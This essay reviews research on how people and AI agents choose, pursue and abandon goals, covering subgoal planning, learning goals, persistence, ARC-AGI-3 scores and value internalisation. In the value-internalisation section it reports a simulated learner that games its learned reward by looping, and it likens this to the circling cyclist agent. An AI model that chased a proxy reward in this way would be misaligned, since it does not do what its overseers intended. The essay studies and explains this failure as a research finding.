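Latent progress also suggests how an agent could know that a goal is attainable before ever reaching it. The students had good reason to believe that each potion had a recipe and that it was one of a few possible orders. Without that knowledge, the same reasoning can be badly wrong. A gambler who has lost 20 times on a slot machine is no closer to winning, and Kate can't list every career and cross them off.

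Eight of the students kept making the same few potions and succeeded on 67% of their turns, more than any other group. When the researchers later tested everyone on all the potions, these eight succeeded only 46% of the time. The largest group, 75 students who had tried to learn more of the recipes, went from 59% to 86%. Eight people are too few for firm conclusions about this strategy, but their results show how a high success rate can come from avoiding anything difficult.

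### Making an easy task harder

Both games gave people a set of goals to choose from, but children at play often make up their own. In *Not Playing by the Rules*, Chu and Schulz (2023) tested 38 four- and five-year-olds in two rooms to see whether children at play choose harder goals than they need to. One room had a cup of pencils on a low desk and more pencils stuck to the wall, some so high that a child had to jump to reach them. The other had a box of stickers in the middle of a spiral of coloured dots on the carpet. The experimenter asked for help getting a pencil or the stickers in one room, and suggested that the child play a game to get them in the other.

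Of the 38 children, 25 did something needlessly difficult when playing and 7 did so when helping. The reported odds ratio of 7 implies that 21 children took extra trouble only when playing and 3 only when helping. With so few children, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 37, so the experiment is good evidence that there is a difference but doesn't show precisely how large it is.

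Most of that evidence comes from the stickers. Twelve of the 19 children who played for the stickers took a roundabout route, and none of the 19 who were helping did. For the pencils, 13 of the 19 children who played and 7 of the 19 who helped reached for the wall, a difference that could be due to chance ($p=0.10$).

Chu and Schulz call the players' behavior *conditionally rational*, meaning that the children set themselves an odd goal and then pursued it efficiently. All 13 who wanted a pencil from the wall reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who avoided the direct route to the stickers kept to the spiral.

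To test whether the children had been efficient only to please an adult, Chu and Schulz ran a further experiment in which 40 children looked for something they needed for a toy, such as a ball for a ramp. The ball could be in a single drawer or in one of twelve others. Another version used toys with two or eight buttons. Only 9 children began with the larger set when they needed the object, but 24 chose it for a game of hide-and-seek. In a repeat with 40 more children, the numbers were 10 and 30. Most of those who chose the larger set for the game correctly said that the smaller one would be easier.

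The word "game" may have contributed to these results, since children know that games have obstacles. Chu and Schulz doubt that this matters much, but they didn't test a version without such words.

Gershman suggests that children choose such goals because the outcome is less predictable and teaches them about their own abilities. This explanation fits a child who isn't sure she can jump high enough better than it fits the child who walked round the spiral five times, at one point putting the stickers back so as to go round again. Gershman's own examples of arbitrary goals include Bruce Masters, who had visited a record 46,495 pubs by 2014, and the last few thousand visits were probably quite predictable. Chu and Schulz suspect that people enjoy inventing problems for their own sake, and that the habit leads to ideas they would not otherwise have had. This is close to March's argument for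 treating goals as hypotheses, but these experiments didn't measure whether the children had any new ideas.

### Finding the goal of an unfamiliar game

AI agents face a related problem in ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of simple video games without instructions. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. It knows from the prompt that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but it has to discover what the keys do, which shapes matter and what counts as winning. Winning is the ultimate goal, and the agent has to try out proximate goals, such as moving one shape onto another, before it knows whether they lead to winning.

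Each game consists of several levels, and scoring depends on how many actions the agent takes. If a good human player needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the agent needs $a$, it scores

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a limit on the credit for beating the human. An agent that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Moves made to explore count the same as moves made to win. However, OpenAI's *how two settings tripled our arc agi 3 scores* points out that models don't know how the test scores them. They see only the grid and the number of the level they are on. A model that explores thoroughly before trying to win is following its prompt, yet it loses points under a rule nobody has told it about.

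When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%, and the other leading models scored between 0.10% and 0.40%. Later levels count for more, but an agent that finished only the first level of every five-level game as efficiently as a good human player would still have scored 6.7%. People did much better, but the claim that humans can solve all the games means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it.

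By November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list doesn't distinguish between the two test setups described in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward the notes it selects. In the adapted setup, software made for a particular company's models also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long records so the model can reuse them.

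| Date | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The July figure comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The November comparison comes from ARC Prize's results, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The March test also used a plain setup, which carried each reply forward to the next turn, so the fair comparison is between 0.5% and 70.3%, a large improvement in eight months even without the adapted software.

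The difference between the two setups shows how much an agent's memory matters. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 points more than it scored in the standard setup with maximum effort. Just as the potion-makers could rule out an order only if they remembered trying it, a game-playing agent can learn that an attempt failed only if it remembers what it was attempting.

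A score combines exploring, learning the rules, identifying the goal and planning, so it doesn't show how much each improved. But GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, which it could hardly have done without knowing what it was trying to do. ARC Prize found that the model turned the games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of them.

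Some of this skill may depend on familiarity with puzzle games. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved much less on a private set of puzzles called Witness. It stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common rules before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Familiarity presumably also helps people who have played many video games make good first guesses.

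The designer of each game chose a correct goal, and the agent moves to the next level when it reaches that goal. Requests from people often lack such a clear signal. Mowshowitz considers GPT-6.2 Astra extremely good at hard problems and very bad at working out what its user wants. This is one reviewer's judgement, but an agent could have this weakness and still get a perfect score on the games.

It would also help to know which goals a player considered and rejected. Recordings of moves don't show this directly, because two players can make the same move for different reasons. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) presents recordings of people thinking aloud while playing ARC-AGI-3. Researchers can compare these with records of AI agents playing the same games.

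### From an hour's game to a career

The monster game took less than an hour, and players could change their minds every few seconds. It shows that people can keep track of their progress and often use it to choose what to do next. They can probably do the same in longer pursuits with frequent feedback, such as learning an instrument. It is much less clear how Kate could use her progress to choose a career. The researchers measured progress from 15 results, which would take Kate five years to collect if she has three important exams a year. Her tastes may also change in that time, whereas the experiments were too short for that to matter much.

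Pursuing the fastest progress for years could also prevent someone from becoming very good at anything. Suppose a musician's skill on any instrument starts at 0 and covers half the remaining distance to 100 each year, reaching 50 after one year and 75 after two. If she always chooses the fastest progress, she will take up a new instrument every year. After four years she will play four instruments at a level of 50, while someone who stayed with the violin will have reached about 94. The violinist would have a better chance of joining an orchestra, but the other musician may have had more fun, so which of them chose better depends on what they wanted from music.

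## Experiments on subgoals, learning goals and persistence

The violinist who stays with one instrument has chosen a goal, but she still has to decide which pieces to learn before an orchestra audition, whether to judge a day's practice by how well she played or by what she found out, and how badly things would have to go before she gave up. Psychologists have studied decisions like these with tasks lasting from under an hour to ten days.

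### Subgoals that save planning

A subgoal can make planning easier. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, imagine someone who wants to post a letter after leaving work. This person rarely walks from work to the post office, so they would have to plan a route. It may be easier to head for the café they visit every morning and plan the rest from there, even if the walk is a little longer.

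In the model, a planner at place $s$ who heads for subgoal $z$ gets the score

$$R(s,z)=-E[\text{length of the route}+\text{time spent planning it}].$$

The planner then picks the sequence of subgoals with the best total score:

$$V(s)=\max_z\{R(s,z)+V(z)\}.$$

Here $z$ can be any available subgoal or the destination itself, where $V$ is zero.

Suppose the post office is ten blocks east of work in a city of square blocks. The planner has no sense of direction and examines every crossing within one block, then within two, and so on. There are $2d^2+2d+1$ crossings within $d$ blocks, so a search ten blocks deep covers 221 of them. Two searches five blocks deep cover only 61 each. In the table, each block walked and each crossing examined counts as one point.

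| Plan | Blocks walked | Crossings examined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the post office | 10 | 221 | 231 |
| Via a café halfway there | 10 | 122 | 132 |
| Via a café halfway there, one block north of the route | 12 | 170 | 182 |
| Via a café halfway there, two blocks north of the route | 14 | 226 | 240 |

A café one block off the route is still a useful subgoal, but a café two blocks off isn't. Whether a subgoal helps also depends on how the agent searches. An agent that wandered at random until it found the post office would usually take longer if it had to find the café first.

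People use the same subgoals for many trips, so Correa and colleagues look for the places that save the most on average across all trips in an area. These places tend to lie on many of the shortest routes. A row of five shops, for example, has ten pairs of shops to walk between. Four of these walks pass the middle shop, three pass each shop next to it, and none pass the end shops.

To test the model, the researchers gave each of 806 people one of 30 random maps, each with eight places. The places appeared in a circle in random order, so people couldn't judge the distances between them from the picture. During each trip, people saw only the connections from where they were, but after every four trips they could study all the connections. After 60 trips, they said which places they would visit on the way, or set as subgoals, for ten journeys of at least three steps.

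The model predicted their answers better than two earlier theories, one in which people divide a map into tightly connected regions and one in which they look for stretches of route they can reuse. But a count of how many shortest routes pass through each place predicted the answers even better. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use a simpler method that gives similar results to this count. People are unlikely to make the count itself, because that would require finding the shortest routes between every pair of places.

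These results rely on people's own reports of their subgoals. When several routes were equally short, about 75% of the time people had taken one that passed through the subgoal they later named, but choosing among those routes at random would have produced about 70%. The tutorial had also used stopping at the midpoint of a road trip as an example of a subgoal, which may have encouraged people to name central places.

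### Points that look ahead

A designer could also help someone who can't plan far ahead by attaching points to each step. *Gamification of Behavior Change* describes a method by Falk Lieder and colleagues for choosing the points so that the best long-run action also looks best now. They use the formula from the shaping theorem, with each situation's true long-run value as the potential.

Suppose a player chooses between two flights. Flight A loses 70 points but leads to another flight that gains 140. Flight B gains 20 points and ends the game. The starting position is therefore worth 70 points, the position after flight A is worth 140, and the end of the game is worth nothing.

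| Flight | Immediate result | Added points | Total shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −70 | 140 − 70 = +70 | 0 |
| B | +20 | 0 − 70 = −70 | −50 |

Without the added points, a player who looks only one flight ahead will choose B. With them, the same player will choose A.

In the first experiment, published in 2019, 186 people routed a plane between six cities. To find the best route, they had to plan four flights ahead and accept some losses along the way. The researchers scored everyone by the original points. The median player lost 18.75 points per round without help and gained 5 with the computed bonuses. Bonuses based on a rough estimate of each city's value also helped, but less.

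Another group saw a bonus for every flight that brought them closer to the most profitable city, with no penalty for flying away from it. The same mistake sent Randløv and Alstrøm's cyclist round in circles. The bonus made a bad short cut look like the best route, and these players did no better than players without help.

A second experiment, with 316 people, showed that how the points were displayed also mattered. One group saw the added points as stars next to the money for each flight. They could have found the best flight by adding the two numbers, but they did not do significantly better than people who saw only the money. When the stars showed the sum, the median result rose from a loss of 73 cents per round to a gain of 17 cents.

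Lieder and colleagues then tried the method on a to-do list. They gave 111 people ten days to complete five writing assignments and paid a $20 bonus only to those who finished all five. One group saw a plain list, and a second saw the same number of points next to every task. A third saw points that reflected how much closer each task would bring them to the bonus, with more points for harder tasks.

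Of the people with computed points, 85% finished all five assignments, compared with 56% of the others. Equal points for every task worked no better than a plain list. The computed points mostly helped people get started. Of those who had them, 87% finished a first assignment, compared with 60% of the others, and about 95% of everyone who finished one assignment finished all five. Lieder told Scientific American that the points give people "proximal, attainable goals that signal that they're making progress".

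In the last experiment, the list contained two projects that took about the same amount of work, but one paid $20 and the other paid $1. Of the people with computed points, 11% worked on the $1 project, compared with 33% of those with a plain list and 42% of those whose points depended only on the length of each task. About 42% of people with computed points finished the $20 project, compared with 35% of those with a plain list, a difference that could easily be chance. So there is clearer evidence that computed points kept people away from the $1 project than that they helped people finish the $20 project.

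The researchers could calculate these points because they had set the prizes themselves and a computer could solve the flight game. The violinist can't do the same, because nobody can tell her how much an hour of scales adds to the rest of her life.

### Near and distant goals

In an early study, Bandura and Schunk (1981) gave some children near subgoals as they taught themselves arithmetic and gave others only a distant goal. The children with near subgoals learned quickly, became more confident and grew more interested in arithmetic, which had not appealed to them much at first. The distant goal had no demonstrable effect.

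A distant goal on its own can even lower performance. In *The effects of proximal and distal goals on performance*, Latham and Seijts (1999) paid 39 young adults for each toy they made. Those given only a distant goal earned less than those told to do their best, and those given near goals as well as a distant one earned the most.

Latham and Seijts think the near goals helped more by giving people information than by making them try harder. A toy-maker whose only target is for the end of the session may not notice that her method is slow until it's too late to change. If she also has a target for every ten minutes, she can notice after the first ten and try something else. Robson's animals gained in the same way by learning from meals instead of births.

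Confidence rose significantly only among the people with near goals, and more confident people tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.45. This doesn't show that confidence raised their earnings, because people who were making more toys also had good reason to feel confident. If the groups were equal, each had only about 13 people. No group had near goals alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether the distant goal added anything to the near ones.

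### Looking for strategies or aiming for a score

A near goal could be to reach a certain score or to learn something. The organisational psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham had found that people usually do better with a specific, difficult target than with an instruction to do their best, and hundreds of studies supported this finding. But in 1989, Ruth Kanfer and Phillip Ackerman found that among people learning to direct simulated air traffic, those with a high target did worse than those who were trying to do their best.

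Dawn Winters and Latham offered an explanation in 1996. A high target again worked better than "do your best" on a task that people could already do, but worse on a harder task that they had to learn. People did best on the harder task when their goal was to discover a certain number of strategies for doing it. This is a *learning goal*, while a target for results is a *performance goal*. In terms of the diner's choice of café, a learning goal directs people to explore, and a performance goal to exploit what they know.

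In *Goal Setting and Goal Orientation*, Seijts, Latham and colleagues (2004) tested this with 170 business students who each ran a simulated mobile phone company for 13 years of game time. The company started with 7% of the market. Each year, the students made decisions in ten areas, such as pricing, advertising and alliances with other firms. They could also spend company money on reports about customers and the industry. For the first eight years, five strategies worked well. Then the government deregulated the industry, and success depended mainly on forming alliances and controlling costs.

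The researchers told all the students that market share was the most important measure. They then asked one group to do their best, another to reach a share of at least 21%, and a third to identify and implement at least six strategies for gaining market share.

| Goal | Share after 2 years | After 8 years | After 13 years | Students who reached 21% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 6.7% | 6.0% | 7.5% | 6 of 59 |
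| Reach 21% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 6.4% | 1 of 61 |
| Find six strategies | 7.7% | 9.0% | 11.1% | 8 of 50 |

The students whose goal was to reach 21% were the least likely to reach it. Those looking for strategies requested about 40% more information than the students with the 21% target and 60% more than those doing their best. They also spent longer on the game, about 102 minutes compared with 91 and 95. Statistical tests suggested that the learning goal worked partly by making students more confident and leading them to search for more information.

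The comparison wasn't entirely even, though. The students with a learning goal also read that thinking about strategies improves performance, which is useful advice in itself. The number six may have been a hint too, since the game contained seven good strategies over its two periods. Most students could see that they would never reach 21%, which probably explains why those with that target became less committed to it as the game went on, so an easier target might have done less harm.

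In the master's thesis *Learning and Performance Goals*, Schmidt (2008) objects that studies of this kind often change both what the goal is about and how specific it is. This is a problem for comparisons with "do your best", which is vague as well as being about results. It's less of a problem for comparing the goal of six strategies with the goal of a 21% share, since both contain a number. However, the students rated the learning goal as hardly more specific than "do your best". Vagueness alone can't explain the learning goal's success, because the students told to do their best also had a vague goal and did worse.

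Seijts and Latham had already found a similar pattern in *The effect of distal learning, outcome, and proximal goals* (2001), where 96 people had to learn to draw up class schedules. People given a difficult target for results again did worse than those told to do their best, while people given a difficult learning goal did better.

*Performance Effects of Motivational State* (Utman, 1997) combined experiments and found that people performed better when they tried to master a task than when they tried to show high ability. The advantage was smaller for young children and may be limited to fairly complex tasks. *A meta-analysis of induced achievement goals* (Noordzij, Giel and van Mierlo, 2021) combined 90 studies with 11,247 participants. It also found that mastery goals improved performance, compared both with goals of performing well and with no goal, but it found no improvement in motivation.

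However, many of the experiments in these reviews asked people to show their ability or to outdo others. That is different from asking them to reach a 21% market share, because someone can aim for a high score without caring how they compare with others. The reviews therefore make it more likely that learning goals help people with unfamiliar tasks, but they don't directly replicate the phone company experiment. *Goal setting in teams* also predicts that the benefit will not carry over from individuals to teams.

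The advantage of a learning goal should disappear once people know how to do the task. According to Seijts and colleagues, Winters and Latham found that people did worse if they kept looking for strategies for a task they had already mastered. A new golfer should therefore aim first to master the grip and learn when to use each club, and later to score 70. The experiments don't show exactly when to switch goals, and a golfer who enjoys experimenting with grips may switch too late.

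### Persisting for too long

People often stick to a goal they have chosen even when another has become better. Molinaro and Collins describe experiments in which people had to reach either of two equally distant targets on a grid as fast as possible. After they had chosen a target and planned their route, a seemingly random disruption moved them closer to the other one. Most still headed for their original target.

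Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, studied this tendency with a fishing game. (The lead author is the psychologist Eleanor Holton, not Richard Holton, the philosopher who wrote about resolutions.) On each turn, players could add fish, crabs or octopuses to a net. The net could hold only one kind of animal, so a player who switched had to empty it first. Players had a fixed number of turns and earned 25 pence for each net they filled. The quantities on offer drifted from turn to turn and sometimes jumped up or down.

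Suppose a net holds 30 animals and already contains 12 fish. If the sea offers three fish per turn, filling the net will take six more turns. If it also offers ten crabs per turn, the player can throw away the fish and fill the net with crabs in three turns. The player should switch, at least if the offers are likely to stay about the same.

The researchers compared 30 players with a program that simulated many futures and chose whichever animal would fill the net soonest on average. The program predicted the players' choices better than simpler rules did, so the players seemed to be looking ahead. But they persisted with their current animal longer than the program would have, especially when the net was nearly full.

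The researchers distinguish two reasons to abandon a net: the supply of the current animal may collapse (*frustration*), or the supply of another may soar (*temptation*). As the net filled up, both influenced people's choices less, but the influence of temptation faded faster, so people increasingly ignored good offers of other animals while still noticing when the one they were collecting ran short.

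Players also paid more attention to the animal they were collecting. In a separate session, pictures of all three animals flashed up for half a second before each choice, and players then clicked on where each one had been. They were faster and more accurate for the animal in their net, and they became more accurate the longer they had been collecting it. They showed this bias even though they knew that their memory for the pictures did not affect the offers. Players with a stronger bias also tended to persist too long with a net, with a correlation of 0.50.

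In brain scans, activity in the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain, followed people's progress with the net even between choices. This link was stronger in people who persisted more. The researchers then tested 23 patients with brain damage in various places. The four with damage to this region persisted less than the other patients and less than healthy people of the same age. In a separate analysis, the researchers picked out the same four and one more, and these five filled their nets in about 0.8 fewer turns on average than the other patients. Five people are too few to show how large the effect is, but carelessness alone would not easily explain the result, because careless switching would have slowed them down.

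### Sunk costs

The best-known explanation for persisting too long is that people can't bear to waste what they have already spent. Someone who has paid £50 for a concert may still go with a fever, although the money is gone either way. Economists call such spending a *sunk cost*. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, so they may carry on with a failing project to avoid admitting the loss.

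The fish in the net aren't a sunk cost in this strict sense, since they still bring the player closer to the next 25 pence. The program took that into account, but people gave the fish more weight than it did. A reluctance to waste fish could explain both this and why people persisted more as the net filled up.

*The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, a 2025 review by Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, argues that sunk costs can't fully explain why people stick with goals, because people become attached to goals before they have invested anything in them. It cites an experiment by Chu and Schulz in which adults and children chose between two goals. Some people learned what each goal would require of them before choosing, and others only afterwards. Those who learned afterwards tended to stick with their choice, even though they had not yet done anything to pursue it.

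This is good evidence that choosing a goal is enough to make people favour it. It doesn't show that sunk costs are unimportant in the fishing game, where people had both chosen an animal and spent several turns collecting it. Their growing attention to that animal doesn't show this either, since people may pay more attention to whatever they have put more effort into. Researchers could separate the two explanations by sometimes giving players a net that a computer had half filled. If players persisted just as long with that net, they could hardly be trying to justify their own earlier effort.

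### Three possible benefits of stubbornness

Even if people persist too long in a game, the same habit might help them elsewhere. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly propose three benefits, which they illustrate with someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne for dinner.

One benefit, which Bratman saw in plans, is that the cook has fewer options to think about. The cook also doesn't have to start considering a curry halfway through, and can ask a housemate to buy the cheese without worrying about changing their own mind by the evening.

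The narrowed attention in the fishing game fits this idea, but the experiment didn't measure whether people who ignored other animals saved any effort. The program that outperformed them was not penalized for the computation it used. If examining a rival offer carefully took a person as much effort as an extra turn, ignoring most rival offers might have been sensible. To test this, researchers could make the offers harder to examine and see whether people became more stubborn.

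Holton, Niv and O'Reilly cite separate evidence that people find it hard to switch between tasks, and that they often choose a goal out of habit and then plan carefully how to achieve it. But difficulty switching alone wouldn't explain why someone making lasagne would drive to a distant shop for pasta sheets when they could easily cook something else. That person is willing to change the rest of their plan for the evening to keep the goal of making lasagne.

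Stubbornness could also protect people from temptation. Suppose a cook values a home-made lasagne at 10 points and a takeaway at 5, and the takeaway would be ready two hours earlier. The cook divides each value by one plus the number of hours until they can eat the meal. The numbers are invented, but many experiments have found that people discount delayed rewards in roughly this way.

| When the cook compares them | Takeaway | Lasagne |
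|---|---|---|
| Eight hours before the takeaway would be ready | 5/9 = 0.56 | 10/11 = 0.91 |
| At the takeaway counter | 5/1 = 5 | 10/3 = 3.33 |

The cook prefers lasagne in the morning but prefers the takeaway once they are at the counter. If they don't reconsider, or don't notice the takeaway at all, they will get the dinner they preferred in the morning. Richard Holton calls this rational non-reconsideration, and selective attention is one way it might work.

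In one study, a reminder of a personal goal such as studying made people slower to recognise a word for a related temptation, such as *basketball*. This suggests that a goal can briefly push a temptation out of mind, but it doesn't show that people then spend longer studying. The fishing game can't show that either, because its tempting offers were often better, and players who ignored them lost money.

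A goal can also motivate people when what they ultimately want is too vague or distant to do so. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly borrow an example from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick. People may take up a sport for exercise or company, but once a game starts, they play to win. A footballer who tried to work out which pass would do most for their health and friendships would play poorly and probably wouldn't enjoy the game. But a footballer who is playing to win may also play on through an injury, after the game has stopped being good for their health.

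Children who spend half an hour building a tower and then happily knock it over seem to enjoy pursuing a goal whose result they don't value. Bandura and Schunk may provide better evidence, because they measured their pupils' interest in arithmetic and found that it grew as the pupils met their subgoals. Latham and Seijts, however, thought that near goals helped their toy-makers mainly by giving them information. None of these experiments tested whether people are reluctant to drop a goal because pursuing it brings an extra reward. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly themselves list when and how goals become rewarding as an open question.

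Researchers have tested parts of each explanation, but they haven't shown that people who stick to their goals do better overall because of any of the three benefits. The clearest direct evidence is that people persist too long in games and that choosing a goal can be enough to make them attached to it. If the benefits explain that attachment, it should be stronger when information takes effort to get, when people expect temptation, and when the goal is abstract, like self-respect, rather than concrete, like a meal. Nobody yet knows whether attachment varies in these ways.

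### Knowing when to give up

Holton, Niv and O'Reilly suggest that people may avoid getting stuck with failing goals by comparing their progress on the current goal with a threshold, such as the average they have come to expect. Many animals seem to search for food this way, leaving a patch when it yields less than the surroundings usually do, so they don't need to keep checking every other patch.

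Someone playing the fishing game by this rule would behave like the simulated agent that stopped only when its target vanished. They would notice if the supply of fish collapsed but miss a sudden offer of 15 crabs. This is close to what Holton and colleagues observed, and it resembles satisficing, with an aspiration level for the current goal. The rule works well when the usual reason to switch is that the current goal has become worse, and badly when better goals often appear.

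Holton, Niv and O'Reilly cite a meta-analysis which found that people who can let go of goals tend to have less stress and better wellbeing. Among people at risk of depression, however, those who let go more easily had more symptoms, perhaps because the symptoms make people abandon goals. In another study, more apathetic people persisted too long with a sequence of actions, so persistence may reflect a failure to stop rather than commitment to a goal.

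## How agents take over what other systems have learned

A habit that someone can't stop may still be sensible, because it formed through an action that kept working, even if they have forgotten why. Instincts and customs can also reflect the results of searches that nobody now alive took part in. A bounded agent can gain a lot by *internalising* such results, which means adopting them as its own goals, habits or beliefs without redoing the work. But it risks adopting some that are wrong or that are right only for other agents.

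### Inventing reasons for what one has already done

People *rationalise* when they act first and then come up with beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible. They often go on to adopt those beliefs and desires. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that this is often useful, even though it looks like a mistake, because evolution, past rewards and culture have shaped many of the things people do without thinking. For example, an infant who crawls to a high edge pulls back by instinct. If the infant then explains this by concluding that heights are dangerous, it is wrong about why it pulled back but gains a true belief about heights.

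A belief can help where an instinct or custom doesn't apply. In Fiji, custom forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood. Most of these foods contain toxins that are especially dangerous to babies, but most women avoid them only because it is the custom. A woman who supposes she avoids these foods because they are poisonous can also work out that she shouldn't feed them to a sick relative.

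Habits can supply subgoals in the same way. Cushman describes a tennis player who habitually runs to the net after serving. Her habit comes from points she has won, and she may never have planned it. If she explains it as an attempt to catch her opponent off balance, she gains a subgoal she can use to plan her next match.

The player still has to invent the right reason. As Cushman points out, recoiling from a snake would also make sense if snakes shot crossbows. He suggests that people weigh how well a belief would explain the action against how plausible it was to begin with. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30% chance that a snake is dangerous. She assumes that someone who knew it was dangerous would recoil 90% of the time, and someone who knew it was harmless 20% of the time (all invented numbers). When she sees herself recoil, she should raise her estimate to

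$$\frac{0.3\times0.9}{0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.2}\approx66\%.$$

But she recoiled by instinct, without knowing anything about the snake. Her new estimate is correct only if her instinct tells dangerous snakes from harmless ones as well as an informed person would. If she recoils from both kinds equally often, her reaction is not evidence either way, and she should have kept her estimate at 30%. Even if the instinct is reliable, she may count it twice, once in her belief about the danger and again in her urge to recoil, as Rayo and Robson's clever animal did with its taste for fat.

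Several commentators doubt that people rationalise in order to learn. Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier think people mainly do it to protect their reputations. They cite experiments in which people rationalised less in private, and others in which having to justify a choice led people to pick a worse option that was easier to defend. In one study, giving reasons made people in Hong Kong more likely to choose a compromise and people in the United States less likely to. Cushman accepts that some rationalising is self-serving and now distinguishes it from the useful kind, but he leaves open whether the two share a mechanism.

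The effect may also be small. Stafford makes this objection in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, and Cushman concedes that it applies to one of his own examples. Experimenters tricked people into believing they had unconsciously chosen Greece or Thailand for a holiday. People then liked their supposed choice more, but only by 0.06 points on a six-point scale. Cushman replies that the experimenters had assigned the choices at random, so there was almost nothing to learn from them. The reply is fair, but it also means that such experiments can't show that rationalising is useful. A better test would start with a habit that experimenters know to be reliable, and measure whether explaining it helps people in new situations.

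Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka argue that rationalising sometimes improves decisions by making beliefs less accurate. The Fijian taboo, for example, includes some harmless relatives of the toxic species. A woman who concludes that all the forbidden species are poisonous is partly wrong, but her belief keeps her safe.

The most important objection for Kate comes from *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020), a commentary by Weinberg and Weinberg. They argue that instincts, norms and habits are poor guides to rare decisions that give people little feedback, such as what to study, whom to marry and how to save for retirement. Someone whose older colleagues save very little may do the same and invent reasons for it, without noticing that those colleagues have a more generous pension. Kate has no habit of choosing careers, so she can learn little by explaining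 her first impulse.

People also turn reasoning into habit, with similar risks. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith notes that a trader who has internalised good rules of thumb for trading bonds will often do better than one who reasons about every trade. Those rules could fail if the trader moved to cryptocurrency.

### After the caregiver leaves

Children often keep to a parent's standards when nobody is there to praise them, but a program that learns from reward would normally stop once the rewards end. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) demonstrated this with a learner on a grid of 25 squares. The learner lost 0.045 points for each step forward, and a simulated caregiver gave it 0.4 points whenever it reached a green square. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left. The learner soon stopped going to the green square, because walking there now only lost points.

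A second learner also trained a separate network to predict how much reward the caregiver would give for each action. When the caregiver left, the learner used these predictions as its reward and kept reaching the green square as often as a learner whose caregiver had stayed.

The predictions also helped the learner on new grids. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained learners on grids with one obstacle, then moved them to grids with five. Learners that practised on the new grids with only predicted praise did better than learners that had stopped learning, and about as well as those that still had a caregiver. To predict praise, the network only has to recognise a move that reaches the square, while the learner has to find a whole route. An agent can therefore adopt a standard before it knows how to meet it, as Callard's music student does.

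In another version, the caregiver rewarded the learner when a second agent reached the green square, and the learner had to move a boulder out of the way for this to happen. The learner kept helping after the caregiver had gone. But Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a real caregiver might offer praise as soon as the boulder moved. The learner could then come to value moving boulders, whether or not it helped anyone.

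A learner separated from its caregiver too early can also internalise the wrong thing. When the prediction network was trained on a twelfth of the data, the learner's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but it reached the green square less often. Like Randløv and Alstrøm's cyclist, it had learned to go round in loops, collecting internal reward for behaviour the caregiver would never have praised.

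More time with the caregiver makes this less likely, since the network's prediction error fell roughly tenfold each time the number of rewards doubled. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a learner should leave when the benefit of further feedback no longer outweighs the effort and delay. They think cultural evolution could settle on roughly the right time, though a child can't calculate it.

The simulation shows one way internalising could work, though children may do it differently. It also rests on the assumption that the caregiver's standards are worth having, and the learner would have adopted bad ones just as faithfully.

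### Why copying may not help a population

Copying a caregiver, a colleague or a neighbour usually takes less effort than finding something out. But *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) showed that a species able to copy doesn't necessarily do better than one that isn't.

Rogers imagined a species called the snerdwump, which has two possible behaviours, only one of which suits the present environment. The right behaviour gives an animal a fitness of 2 and the wrong one 0, so an animal that guesses averages 1. Some snerdwumps study the environment for themselves and always find the right behaviour, but the effort reduces their fitness by ½, to 1.5. The others copy a random member of the previous generation, which takes no effort.

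In each generation there is a chance $u$ of a disturbance, after which either behaviour is equally likely to be right. Older information is then no better than a guess. If a share $p$ of the population copies, the chance that a copier's information goes back exactly $\tau$ generations to someone who studied the environment is $p^{\tau-1}(1-p)$. The chance of no disturbance since then is $(1-u)^\tau$. A copier's average fitness is therefore

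$$1+\sum_{\tau=1}^{\infty}p^{\tau-1}(1-p)(1-u)^{\tau}=1+\frac{(1-p)(1-u)}{1-p(1-u)}.$$

The table shows the results when $u$ is 20%. These numbers are simpler than those in Rogers's own graph, but they lead to the same conclusion.

| Share who copy | Fitness of copiers | Fitness of those who learn for themselves | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.80 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 1.50 | 1.58 |
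| 75% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 90% | 1.29 | 1.50 | 1.31 |
| Everyone | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

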